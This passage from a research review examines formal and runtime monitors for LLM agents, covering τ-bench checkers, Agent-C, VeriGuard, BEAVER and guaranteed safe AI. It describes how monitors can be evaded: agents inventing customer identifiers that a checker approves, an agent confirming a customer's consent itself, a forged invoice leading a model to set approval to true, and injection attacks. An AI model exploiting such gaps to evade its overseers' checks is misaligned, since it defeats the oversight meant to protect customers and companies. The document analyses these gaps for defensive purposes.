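Safe success was already close to zero without a checker. With one it stayed the same or rose slightly, in the best case from 1 to 7 of 150 runs. These figures therefore do not support the conclusion that blocking unsafe actions stopped agents from finishing their work safely. Agents with either kind of checker also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, which the table does not show. Sah and colleagues call this extra computation the verifier tax.

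The 94% comes from a single setting, GPT-OSS-20B in retail. Unsafe successes there fell only from 21.2% to 20.9% of runs, though they should have become rare if the checker had stopped nearly all violations. The main reason appears to be that the checker and the final audit applied different rules. Nearly all the violations in this setting were invented identifiers. In one run, a customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated shop accepted this as identification. The audit counted such lookups as violations, but the checker had instructions to always approve tools that search for a customer's identity, so it let through the most common violation.

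Other details make the 94% hard to interpret. Sah and colleagues don't give the counts behind it, and elsewhere they mention only three safety rejections for this model in retail. They also describe a GPT-OSS-20B run with the policy checker on an airline task as a safe success, but their results show none for that combination. The run may come from a separate set, or the audit may have found a violation that they don't describe.

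After three rejections in a row, the system let the agent's last proposal through. This seemingly serious flaw came up in only 28 runs, and treating those runs as failures changed the results by at most one success.

The study offers some evidence that small models recover badly from a rejection. In most settings, agents completed 6% to 24% of the tasks in which the checker or the simulated shop had rejected something. But harder tasks may also lead to more rejections, so the rejections may not have caused the failures.

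Dantas and colleagues consider the verifier tax the most consequential empirical finding in their review, but they rate its certainty as very low and note that nobody has replicated it independently. A replication with the same checker would provide little evidence about formal monitors or current models. It would be more useful if the checker and the audit applied the same rules. Sah and colleagues suggest one such rule, which is to reject any identifier that did not appear in an earlier tool result. This rule has the same form as the known-payee rule, so a monitor like MonPoly could enforce it without calling a language model.

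### Live enforcement with formal rules

Agent-C gives a more direct test of formal monitoring, also on τ-bench. Its rule for retail orders allows the agent to open an order only after a successful identity lookup that returned the order's owner. When Agent-C rejects a call from an open-weight model, it discards the offending part of the model's output and has the model generate a different call. With a commercial model, it has to ask for a new answer. Kamath and colleagues measured how many runs obeyed the policy, and how many both obeyed it and completed the task:

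| Model and domain | Obeyed policy, no monitor | Obeyed and completed, no monitor | Obeyed and completed, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

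Every run with Agent-C obeyed the policy, which is almost guaranteed by design because Agent-C blocks the calls that would break it. Safe completion, in the last column, is more informative. It rose in every setting and roughly doubled for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. This is strong evidence that enforcement doesn't always reduce the useful work an agent does. The experiment is not a replication of Sah and colleagues' study, which used different models and a different definition of a violation.

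Still, agents that obeyed the policy did not always finish the task. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the airline domain, compliance rose by 30 points but safe completion rose by only 1.5. Most of the runs that would have broken a rule apparently followed the policy instead but failed to complete the task. A bank or an airline may prefer this, since a person can take over an unfinished task more easily than undo a wrong transaction.

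Kamath and colleagues also wrote the same policies as AgentSpec rules. With these rules, 84% of Qwen3-32B's retail runs obeyed the policy. Only 37.4% both obeyed it and completed the task, compared with 53.3% for Agent-C. In the airline domain, AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C on this combined measure (38.7% against 35.8%), although about a fifth of its runs broke the policy. Agent-C was slower, averaging 480 seconds per run with Qwen3-32B, compared with 409 for AgentSpec and 333 with no monitor.

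The perfect compliance does not guarantee that the customer agreed to a transaction. Kamath and colleagues added a tool, action_confirmed, that records the customer's agreement so that Agent-C has an event to check. The agent itself calls this tool. If it does so when the customer has not agreed, the trace still contains a confirmation, and Agent-C allows the transaction.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a smaller test on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which a set of rules checked an airline agent's changes to bookings. In 100 runs, no change that broke the rules went through. Ten attempts that succeeded without the rules failed with them, but in six of the ten the rules blocked nothing, so those six failures were ordinary variation between runs.

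The rules blocked one call that appears in the benchmark's reference solution. A customer with a basic-economy ticket wanted different flights, which the airline allows only after an upgrade to a better cabin. The reference solution upgrades the ticket and then changes the flights. The agent chose the same two steps but requested the flight change first. A refusal that named the broken rule would have given it the information it needed to continue.

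## Turning written rules and plans into logic

Agent-C can enforce a rule only after somebody has translated it from English into logic. Every proof, model checker and monitor depends on this translation, because each one establishes something about the formula, not the English rule the company cares about. A wrong formula can be syntactically valid, refer to real events and cause no error message in any tool.

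### Three readings of one sentence

Suppose the payment company's handbook says "Transfers above 10,000 dollars need a manager's approval." The formula starts with

always ( transfer(p, a) and a > 10,000 → … )

and an engineer could reasonably complete it in any of these ways:

- Any approval: a manager has approved some payment to somebody.
- Payee approval: a manager has approved some payment to p.
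- Exact approval: a manager has approved a payment of a to p, and the agent has made no transfer of a to p since.

Short traces show where the readings differ:

| Trace | Any approval | Payee approval | Exact approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| approved(A, 14,000), transfer(B, 14,000) | allowed | breach | breach |
| approved(A, 14,000), transfer(A, 90,000) | allowed | allowed | breach |
| approved(A, 14,000), transfer(A, 14,000), transfer(A, 14,000) | allowed | allowed | breach |

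The payment to B distinguishes "any approval" from the other two readings, and the payment of 90,000 dollars distinguishes "payee approval" from "exact approval". All three formulas forbid a large transfer with no approval, so the PocketFlow pipeline's checks for empty specifications would not catch the loose formulas.

Even the strictest formula contains a decision that the handbook does not settle, and no human or machine translator can work it out from the sentence alone. If a manager approves two identical instalments of 14,000 dollars on Monday and the agent pays both on Friday, the formula treats the second payment as a breach because the agent has already made a transfer since the latest approval. To allow the second payment, the company has to count approvals or number them.

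### How often translations are wrong

Dantas and colleagues report that only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL were semantically correct. PDDL is a standard notation that describes a planning problem by its objects, the facts that hold at the start and the facts that must hold at the end. The figures come from *Planetarium*, a benchmark that Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues first posted in July 2024. The models translated English descriptions of three toy worlds, such as a robot arm stacking blocks. To check each translation, a program turned it and the reference solution into graphs, added facts that the goal implied, and looked for a way to match the objects so that the graphs agreed.

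Given no examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote PDDL that a program could read in 96.1% of cases and that a planner could solve in 94.4%, but only 24.8% described the right problem. In about 70% of cases, a planner would have produced a valid plan for the wrong task. Gemma 2 27B, an open model trained on the benchmark's own examples, described the right problem in 34.2% of cases. The often-quoted range of 24.8% to 34.2% therefore comes from two 2024 models tested on puzzles rather than safety rules.

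Many of the mistakes came from the models adding object types that these versions of the puzzles do not have, probably because many published versions do. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored the extra types.

Later results depend heavily on the wording of the task. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on 60 Planetarium problems. It matched the reference in 26.7% of cases after up to two rounds of repair, and in 41.7% when the prompt included a worked example. On another benchmark, AutoPlanBench, the same model reached 84.2% on the same three toy worlds without an example. AutoPlanBench's descriptions come from templates that turn each formal fact into a sentence, so the model only has to reverse the process. Planetarium's descriptions often summarise, for instance with an instruction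 for the arm to invert every stack. Rosa and colleagues saw the same general pattern with the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Many answers passed the automatic checks, but the share matching the reference varied more.

A test with 2026 models gives better results, but it measures something easier, which is whether the resulting plan works. In Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues' *PDDLCoder* (2026), a model writes both the rules of a small world and the problem to solve, a planner finds a plan, and a simulator carries it out. With DeepSeek v4 Flash, 95 of 106 plans worked (89.6%). In nine cases (8.5%) the formal description was well formed and solvable but its plan failed; with Gemma 4 31B this happened in 31 cases (29.2%). A working plan does not show that the description was right, because if the model had left out a prohibition, the planner might still have found a plan that happened not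 to violate it.

Safety rules for agents are usually temporal, and current models are good at translating short, clear temporal sentences into logic. In *NeuroSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) scored 96.4% on one benchmark and 100% on another after removing nearly a third of the sentences in the two sets because they were ambiguous. For example, "First go to A, then proceed to B and stay there" leaves it unclear whether a visit to B before A is allowed. With the ambiguous sentences included, the scores were 87.8% and 75.8%.

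Real rules are longer than the sentences in the first benchmark, which average nine words. The sections of Virginia's driving law that Saha and colleagues also tried average 273. Four translators (two models at two settings each) produced equivalent formulas for 86.7% of the benchmark sentences but only 25.0% of the driving-law sections. A bank's compliance manual is probably more like the driving law. Dantas and colleagues found no study with a semantic error rate below 10% in open-ended domains. NeuroSTAR's best scores don't change that, because they come from cleaned-up benchmarks.

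### Translating a plan and checking it

An agent's plans can be translated into formal terms, just as rules can. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues at J.P. Morgan's AI research group had language models turn plans into state graphs and goals into temporal formulas. They then used the model checker NuSMV to test whether the graphs satisfied the formulas.

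The language model represents each fact as a yes/no variable and sets its starting value. It writes each action as a permitted change with conditions attached, and adds a counter that keeps the actions in the plan's order. It writes the goal as the formula "eventually goal". In a plan to pay a supplier, for example, "approved" would be a fact, and the action "pay" would require it. If the language model left out that requirement, NuSMV would confirm that a plan without approval reaches its goal.

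The dataset was a simplified form of PlanBench, a planning benchmark, in which the only question is whether a plan is valid. The team gave each model one worked example and also asked it to judge the plans directly, for comparison. When the model checker could not read the translation, the result was "unknown". The published accuracy excludes those cases, but the last column below includes them.

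| Method | Accuracy where there was a verdict | No verdict | Correct verdicts among all plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, translation and model checker | 95.89% | 6.87% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5, direct judgement | 99.59% | 0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o, translation and model checker | 52.06% | 34.61% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4o, direct judgement | 80.37% | 0% | 80.4% |

The formal method made both models less accurate. With GPT-5, it gave a wrong verdict or none on about one plan in nine, compared with one in 240 when GPT-5 judged the plans directly. Most of its wrong verdicts were rejections of valid plans. It rejected about one valid plan in 15, while about one in 180 of the plans it approved was invalid.

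Ramani and colleagues also found several translations that passed the model checker without fully capturing the plan's intent. They did not count these cases or classify the errors. Accuracy cannot reveal them, because a translation that omits a condition still gives the right verdict on every plan that meets that condition. Formal translation adds a state graph and a formula that a person can inspect, but these are useful only if someone does so.

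### VeriGuard: what is proved and what a model judges

Google's *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) translates a rule into a program, then checks each of the agent's actions with it. A language model takes a request in English and a description of the agent, and writes a Python policy function, which returns "allow" or "deny", and a list of constraints the function should meet. The model then flags ambiguities for the user to resolve. If no user is available, it picks the reading it rates most plausible.

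Next, the model writes tests and revises the function until it passes. Finally, it rewrites the constraints as a contract for Nagini, a verifier for Python programs, which tries to prove

{ C_pre } policy { C_post }

where C_pre stands for the contract's preconditions and C_post for its postconditions. If the proof fails, the model revises the policy or the constraints and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

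While the agent runs, a language model fills in the function's arguments from the agent's recent inputs and outputs. The function then determines whether the action may go ahead.

| Part of VeriGuard | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Reading of the English request | A language model's judgement, and the user's answers if there are any |
| Constraints and contract | A language model's judgement |
| Policy function | Tests written by a language model, and a proof that the function meets the contract |
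| Arguments supplied for each action | A language model's judgement |

For the payment agent, Nagini could prove that the function denies every transfer above 10,000 dollars when the argument "approved" is false. But if an invoice falsely states that the manager has agreed, the model that fills in the arguments might set "approved" to true. The function would then allow the payment, even though the theorem is still correct. Taking the value of "approved" from the approval system's log instead of the model would close this gap.

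Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, which attacks agents through planted instructions, false memories and hidden triggers. Without a defence, attacks on agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 51.9% of the time on average. VeriGuard reduced this to zero and raised the share of tasks completed under attack from 42.1% to 63.3%. It also reduced attack success to zero with the other three models.

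A simpler guard, which only asked a language model whether each action complied with the policy, also stopped every attack, so the proof does not explain VeriGuard's result. When the team added VeriGuard's parts one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before the proof step, so the experiment could not show any further benefit from proving. Agents did complete more tasks with VeriGuard than with the simpler guard, 63.3% against 40.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 85.1% against 68.3% with Claude Sonnet 4. Some of that difference may come from how VeriGuard responds to a breach. With Gemini, agents completed 44.6% of tasks when VeriGuard only stopped the offending tool call, and 63.3% when it also told the agent which rule it had broken.

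On EICU-AC, a test of access to hospital records, VeriGuard made every decision correctly. On Mind2Web-SC, which restricts what certain users may do on websites, the version with GPT-4o was right 95.1% of the time and caught 99% of forbidden actions. The forbidden actions it missed must have got through because of a wrong constraint, a wrong argument or a function that Nagini could not verify. Miculicich and colleagues say the main limitation is that the soundness of the verification depends on users checking that the constraints express what they meant.

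### When one model writes both the rule and the check

If the language model in VeriGuard interprets "a manager's approval" as any approval, it will write a function, tests and a contract that all accept any approval. The tests will pass and the proof will succeed, but they show only that the model's outputs agree with one another. This helps catch slips in the code, but not a misreading of the rule. Letting the model revise the constraints after a failed proof adds another risk, since it can make the proof succeed by weakening the rule. The PocketFlow pipeline avoids this by allowing repairs only to the proof file. Specifications inferred from existing code are similarly circular.

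Asking a model to review the translation is of limited help. Rosa and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini both to write PDDL and to review it, then judged 24 of the translations by hand. The model's verdict matched theirs in 13 cases, about what would be expected by chance. Three of the 12 translations it accepted were unfaithful, and eight of the 12 it rejected were faithful.

A second check adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first, and a copy of the same model may make most of them.

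### Finding a wrong translation

A trace like the ones in the table is easier to judge than a formula. A manager who has never seen temporal logic can say whether an approval for supplier A should allow a payment to supplier B. A solver can find such traces automatically by searching for ones that satisfy "any approval" but violate "payee approval". *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) applied a similar method to medical devices and found that concrete counterexamples from a solver were the most effective feedback for repairs.

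PDDLCoder uses concrete examples too. A reviewing model receives the English description and the finished plan, but not the PDDL, so the formal text cannot influence its judgement. In one task, a robot moves coloured rings between pegs, and the models often wrote rules that let the robot take a ring from underneath another. The PDDL was valid, but the plan was physically impossible, which the reviewer could detect from the plan. Of the 106 plans, 95 worked with the reviewer, compared with 73 without it.

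Finding contrasting traces requires at least two candidate formulas, which NeuroSTAR gets from its four translators. It converts each formula into an automaton, a state machine that accepts exactly the traces the formula allows, and subtracts the automata from one another to find traces on which they disagree. A language model judges whether each trace fits the original English, and the translators revise their formulas until they largely agree. Compared with asking the same models once, this raised scores modestly, from 93.4% to 96.4% on one cleaned-up benchmark and from 97.4% to 100% on the other. On the ambiguous version of the second benchmark, the score fell slightly, from 76.5% to 75.8%.

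If all four translators make the same mistake, NeuroSTAR accepts the formula because it finds no disagreement. Saha and colleagues judged this rare enough to leave unchecked. But models can share mistakes because they learn from much the same public examples, as happened in Planetarium when model after model added object types. The medical-device study instead treated disagreement between repeated formalisations as a sign that the requirement itself was ambiguous. This is a safer use, since somebody can then rewrite the requirement.

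For the driving laws, Saha and colleagues had no correct formulas to compare with. For each law, they took a shortest trace that violated the formula and asked two people whether it broke the law, with a third to settle disagreements. It did for 89 of 106 laws. This test catches formulas that are too strict, but it can miss ones that are too loose. For example, a shortest trace that violates the "any approval" formula is a large transfer with no approval. That also breaks the handbook's rule, so the loose formula would pass. Reviewers also need to see traces that the formula allows, such as the payment to B.

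Back-translation turns the formula into English so that a person can compare it with the original. A loose paraphrase can hide an error, since "large transfers need a manager's approval" is a fair description of all three readings. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, address this problem for permission policies. Their tool works out exactly which requests a policy allows and has a language model simplify the description. It then measures how well the simplified version matches the policy, and uses the exact description if the match is too poor. In a user study, the tool raised the accuracy of people reviewing policy changes from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of the task. Permission policies concern single requests, so the result may not apply to rules about the order of events.

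*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) makes part of the translation mechanical. A model writes an intermediate form, and a fixed procedure converts it into temporal logic while preserving its structure. This removes one source of error, but a model that misreads the original sentence will still write the wrong intermediate form.

All these methods work best when a person has little to check. The payment company could have a manager and an engineer review the formula, the definitions of "transfer" and "approved", and a dozen traces with their expected verdicts. The traces should include the two identical instalments, because only the company can decide that case. A language model can write the policy code and the machine-checked proof. If the company later edits the handbook, the reviewers can recheck the same traces and mark any whose verdict should change.

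## What can be proved about the model itself and about the world it acts on

A formally verified harness can block unapproved transfers, but it cannot guarantee that the model writes honest emails to suppliers or that managers approve only genuine invoices. The emails depend on the model's behaviour, and the approvals depend on people and events outside the software. Researchers have tried to extend proofs to both the model and the world outside the software.

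### Proving that a whole region of inputs is safe

A neural network is a very long formula with fixed numbers in it. In a common design, each neuron adds up its inputs with different weights and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Engineers write this as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Neural network verification takes a network f, a region X of inputs and a region Y of acceptable outputs, and tries to prove that

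for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

A long-standing test case, ACAS Xu, consists of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the situation in the air. A proof covers every combination of inputs within the stated ranges.

A network with two neurons is enough to show the difficulty. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

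Each term lies between 0 and 1, so a quick calculation gives y ≤ 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two terms are never positive together. The network therefore meets a specification of y ≤ 1.5, but the quick calculation cannot prove it. Treating x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 as separate cases gives the exact maximum. However, a network with n neurons that could be on or off may need up to 2ⁿ cases.

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the exact problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Anyone can check a proposed violation quickly, but no known method can always find one, or rule one out, in a reasonable time. The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose a, b and c are inputs equal to 0 or 1, and the puzzle requires "a or not b or c". The neuron

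max(0, 1 − a − (1 − b) − c)

outputs 1 when the requirement fails and 0 when it holds. With one such neuron for each requirement, and a few more to force the inputs to be 0 or 1, asking whether the network can reach a certain output amounts to asking whether the puzzle has a solution.

Verifiers therefore use approximations, and the errors can build up with depth. Suppose one layer replaces the numbers a and b with a + b and a − b, and the next layer does the same and halves the results. Together the two layers return the original a and b. But if a and b each lie between −1 and 1, a verifier that tracks only a range for each number computes −2 to 2 after the second layer, which is twice the true range. Every pair of layers doubles the estimated range, so after 20 layers it is 1,024 times too wide. Better verifiers also track how the numbers relate to one another, which removes the error in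 this example, but they still lose precision at neurons that could be on or off. When the bounds are too loose, these verifiers split the problem into a growing number of cases.

### From competition networks to language models

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the field's annual contest. Thirteen tools competed on 3,618 problems. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one cost 150. The networks were small by the standards of language models:

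| Network | Parameters | What the tools tried to prove |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to one or more pixels |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives a shift of up to 1/255 in every colour value |
| Sentence classifiers | About 4,000 | Every point in a box of sentence codes gets the same label |
| Llama 3.3 (not in the contest) | 70 billion | |

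Llama 3.3, an open language model from 2024, is about 500 times the size of the largest network in the contest. It is roughly a million times the size of the contest's transformers, which are the more relevant comparison because language models share their basic design. Those transformers labelled only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Their designers had limited them to two or three narrow layers and replaced one standard component so that verification tools could analyze them.

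Parameter count is a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify, since a large network can be easy to verify over a tiny region and a small one can be hard. Kaulen contributed a set of image classifiers specially trained to be easier to certify. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, still timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each. One of these networks labelled 57% of images correctly, and 35% of images had a label that was proved correct.

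Verifying the sentence classifiers comes closest to verifying a chatbot. One classifier has to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier draws a box around the numbers for several of its paraphrases. It then tries to prove that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. The proof does not cover the larger model that produced the numbers, and a paraphrase nobody thought of may fall outside the box.

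A verifier needs a definition of the output region Y, however fast it runs. Engineers can define Y for an aircraft by comparing five numbers, but nobody has a formula that separates harmful text from harmless text, and small changes in wording can reverse a sentence's meaning. Researchers who want proofs about language models therefore use a fixed program to judge each reply, and ask instead how likely the model is to produce a reply that the program rejects.

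### BEAVER: adding up the probability of every reply

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each run of the network, called a forward pass, gives a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a program can judge each complete reply, the chance of an acceptable one is

P = Σ μ(s), summing over all acceptable replies s

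where μ(s) is the probability of reply s. There are far too many replies to list, but Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, showed that listing the likeliest ones gives firm limits on P. Their verifier keeps a tree of the beginnings it has explored. At each step it picks the likeliest unresolved entry. If that entry is a complete reply, the judging program accepts or rejects it. Otherwise one forward pass extends it by every possible next token. At any moment,

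lower bound = total probability of the accepted replies

upper bound = 1 − total probability of the rejected replies

Suppose the payment model has just read an invoice and must reply in two tokens, and the rule forbids "pay now". The first token is "ask" with probability 0.70, "pay" with probability 0.25 and "wait" with probability 0.05. After "ask", the second token is "manager" with probability 0.90 and "supplier" with probability 0.10. After "pay", it is "now" with probability 0.60 and "later" with probability 0.40.

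| Work done so far | Accepted | Rejected | Unresolved | Bounds on P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the first tokens | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Extend "ask", accept "ask manager" | 0.63 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.63 to 1 |
| Extend "pay", judge the four complete replies | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 to 0.85 |

Three forward passes are enough to prove that the chance of a forbidden reply is between 15% and 20%. The calculation uses the model's own probabilities instead of a sample of its replies, so the range needs no confidence level. Only the replies that begin with "wait" remain unresolved.

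Wadhwa and colleagues proved that no order of exploration needs fewer forward passes than always extending the likeliest unfinished beginning. If the user wants to resolve everything with a probability above some tolerance ε, any verifier must extend every unfinished beginning that is likelier than ε. Adding a token never makes a beginning more probable, so a verifier that always takes the likeliest one extends only those beginnings.

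The tests covered five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on tasks involving private email addresses, insecure code and toxic text. Each task had 300 prompts, which combined ordinary requests with instructions meant to provoke a violation. A prompt counted as risky if the chance of a violation was above 10%, safe if it was at most 10%, and open if the bounds did not establish either.

| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / open | Toxic text: risky / safe / open |
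|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Qwen3-30B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

The verifier uses only the network's output probabilities, and checking a prompt took about two minutes, so the network's size is no longer the main obstacle.

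The paper's main comparison overstates BEAVER's advantage over sampling. It reports that BEAVER identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts, but the sampling baseline also had to produce bounds that hold with certainty, so it summed the probabilities of the distinct replies it drew and made no use of repeats. An ordinary statistical test would do much better. For Gemma, toxic replies made up at least 68% of the probability on the average toxicity prompt. Five toxic replies in ten samples would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is above 10%. Ten samples take at most 320 forward passes, while BEAVER averaged 595. In such cases, BEAVER adds certainty and a result that others can reproduce exactly.

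Certainty would be more valuable for showing that violations are rare, but this is difficult to prove with the method. On toxic text, the average bounds on the chance that Qwen3-4B gives an acceptable reply are 68.4% and 90.8%. To prove a violation rate below 1%, the verifier would have to accept replies that together make up more than 99% of the probability, and there are too many unlikely replies to check.

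BEAVER's calculation becomes harder as replies get longer. If a model always had two equally likely next tokens, the experiments' budget of 2,500 forward passes would let BEAVER cover every possible 11-token reply but not every 12-token one. Replies in the experiments had at most 32 tokens, whereas an agent may write thousands in a run, and the results of its tool calls come from outside the model. The method better suits a single short decision, such as which tool to call next. Even then, the bounds apply only to one exact prompt, so they must be recalculated if an attacker rewords the invoice.

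The judge's mistakes also carry over into the guarantee. In the toxicity test, the judge was a small neural network called Detoxify, so BEAVER bounds the chance that Detoxify flags an output as toxic, whether or not a person would. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that ordinary benchmarks rely on the same judges.

One of their side experiments concerns models that write out their reasoning before they answer, which people often check by reading that reasoning. The team sampled reasoning from two models and then bounded the probability of each possible kind of answer. When the code drafted in the reasoning was secure, the final answer still had more than a 10% chance of being insecure in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other, a risk that a reviewer who read only the reasoning would have missed.

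Another approach gives up the upper bound and searches directly for harmful replies. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) steer a model towards harmful text by changing its internal activity, then add up the probabilities that the unsteered model gives to the harmful replies they find. The total can never exceed the true chance of harm, however crude the steering is. This method can expose a danger that ordinary sampling would probably miss, but finding nothing would not show that the model is safe.

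### C3LLM and Lumos: bounds over a distribution of prompts

Companies usually want to know how a model behaves across many prompts. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) estimates the chance that a conversation ends with the model revealing dangerous information, such as how to make a toxin. Its system, C3LLM, links questions with similar meanings in a graph and treats a conversation as a random route through it. In one version, the simulated attacker moves towards the dangerous question after each answer and backs away after each refusal. A judging program marks each conversation as harmful or not, and a standard formula converts the number of harmful conversations into a 95% confidence interval for that chance.

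The lower end of the interval reached 70% for the worst model. Mistral Large and DeepSeek-R1 carried the highest risks, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier the lowest. All four models are now old, so the figures are dated, but the method is still useful because it needs no access to a model's internal probabilities and works on conversations of several turns, which BEAVER cannot handle.

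*Lumos*, by Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), is a programming language for describing such distributions. The user writes a short program that assembles random prompts, and the system samples them and computes the interval. In one example, the program generates street scenes in a driving simulator, and a model that can read images has to answer whether the car may turn right. With 200 scenes in each kind of weather, the interval for Qwen2-VL's rate of correct answers was 78% to 88% in clear weather and 3% to 10% in heavy rain.

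Chaudhary and colleagues call the result in the rain a critical safety risk, but whether it is one depends on the specification. The correct answer was always "yes", so every error was a refusal to turn, and a model that always answered "yes" would have scored perfectly. In the example they print, the model declined because of poor visibility. Their braking test gives better evidence of danger, although the intervals for both tests are equally sound statistically. In clear weather, another model, Llava, was right only 19% to 30% of the time about whether the car needed to stop, and in one scene it advised driving on towards a barrier in plain view.

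Lumos can also call BEAVER on each sampled prompt. When the team drew one reply per prompt with the usual settings, Qwen3-4B withheld private email addresses between 94% and 99% of the time. When they used BEAVER to bound the probability of withholding across all possible replies, the average bounds were 52% and 76%. Chaudhary and colleagues attribute the gap to a difference in settings. Chatbots normally run with settings that favour likely tokens, while BEAVER uses the unadjusted probabilities. A company that controls its own settings may therefore face less risk than BEAVER's bounds suggest, but anyone who downloads an open model can choose any settings.

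All these intervals depend on the distribution that the user chose. Wadhwa and colleagues also sampled prompts, and found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of their privacy prompts were risky for every model. They had built those prompts to extract addresses, so the figure does not describe ordinary use. It also does not cap the risk from a cleverer attacker. Chaudhary and colleagues argue that this kind of statistical certification is the strongest guarantee attainable for real deployments. That may be true of what a model writes, but a proof about the harness covers an agent's actions under every prompt, including prompts outside the chosen distribution.

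### Guaranteed safe AI: a proof that includes the world

Some researchers want proofs to reach further, to the effects of an AI system on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out this programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), whose 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They propose three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
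- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world that the model describes.

The guarantee can be a probability. If W is the set of worlds that the model allows, the verifier might show that

for every w in W, the chance of an unacceptable effect is at most δ

For the payment agent, the world model would have to include the bank, the suppliers and the managers. The specification could then be "the company loses no money to fraud", which is much closer to what the company wants than a rule about log entries.

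Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests and good behaviour in training are not enough for very capable systems, because neither rules out failure in situations that nobody tried. Engineers in other dangerous fields already have to state a limit on the risk and justify it with a model of how things fail. With a checkable proof, regulators and rival companies or countries would also not have to trust the developer. The world model can leave open whatever nobody knows, as long as the real world is among the possibilities it allows. Software can watch for observations that contradict the model and switch the system to a safer mode.

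Andrew Dickson disputed this in an essay of the same year, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Dickson argued that a proof is about symbols, so a guarantee about a physical system is only as good as the approximation that links the symbols to the system. The threats that worry people most involve biology and human behaviour, which nobody can model in enough detail. Even with a perfect set of laws, we would need accurate data about the starting conditions, and most of those data do not exist. A buyer also cannot confirm a guarantee about a physical machine just by checking a proof, because someone has to inspect the machine and keep inspecting it. Dickson doubted that advances in AI would remove these limits in time to help.

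Proponents answer the complaint about detail by saying that a model can be cautious instead of detailed. An engineer can show that a bridge will stand without tracking every molecule, by assuming weaker steel and heavier traffic than anyone expects. This works well when cautious assumptions still leave something useful to prove. It is harder to apply to the manager in the payment example, because the only assumption about a person that is certain to be true is that they might approve anything. Under that assumption, the company can still prove "no large payment without approval", but it cannot prove "no loss to fraud", because the manager might approve a forged invoice. To prove the second rule, the company needs a world model that limits how often managers are deceived, and an agent that writes persuasive messages could raise that rate.

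Dickson's argument about approximation can be put as simple arithmetic. Let η be the chance that the real world lies outside the model. Then

chance of harm ≤ δ + η

If the proof gives a δ of one in a million but there is a 1% chance (η) that the world model is wrong, the overall bound on the chance of failure is about 1%. No proof within the model can reduce η. Evidence about η has to come from observation, which has the same limits on rare events as simulated tests. The proposal therefore looks most promising in environments that people built and whose rules they know, such as software, payment systems and parts of an electricity grid, and weakest where harm depends on someone's judgement.

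Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of speculative research, committed £59 million to the idea through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed. The plan published in 2024 was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to check what other AI systems propose to do. One part of the plan covered the mathematical languages and software for writing models, specifications and proofs. Others covered the machine learning needed to produce them and trials in areas such as energy networks. The trial areas fit the argument above because their operators already keep quantitative models of the equipment.

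### What cheap proofs change

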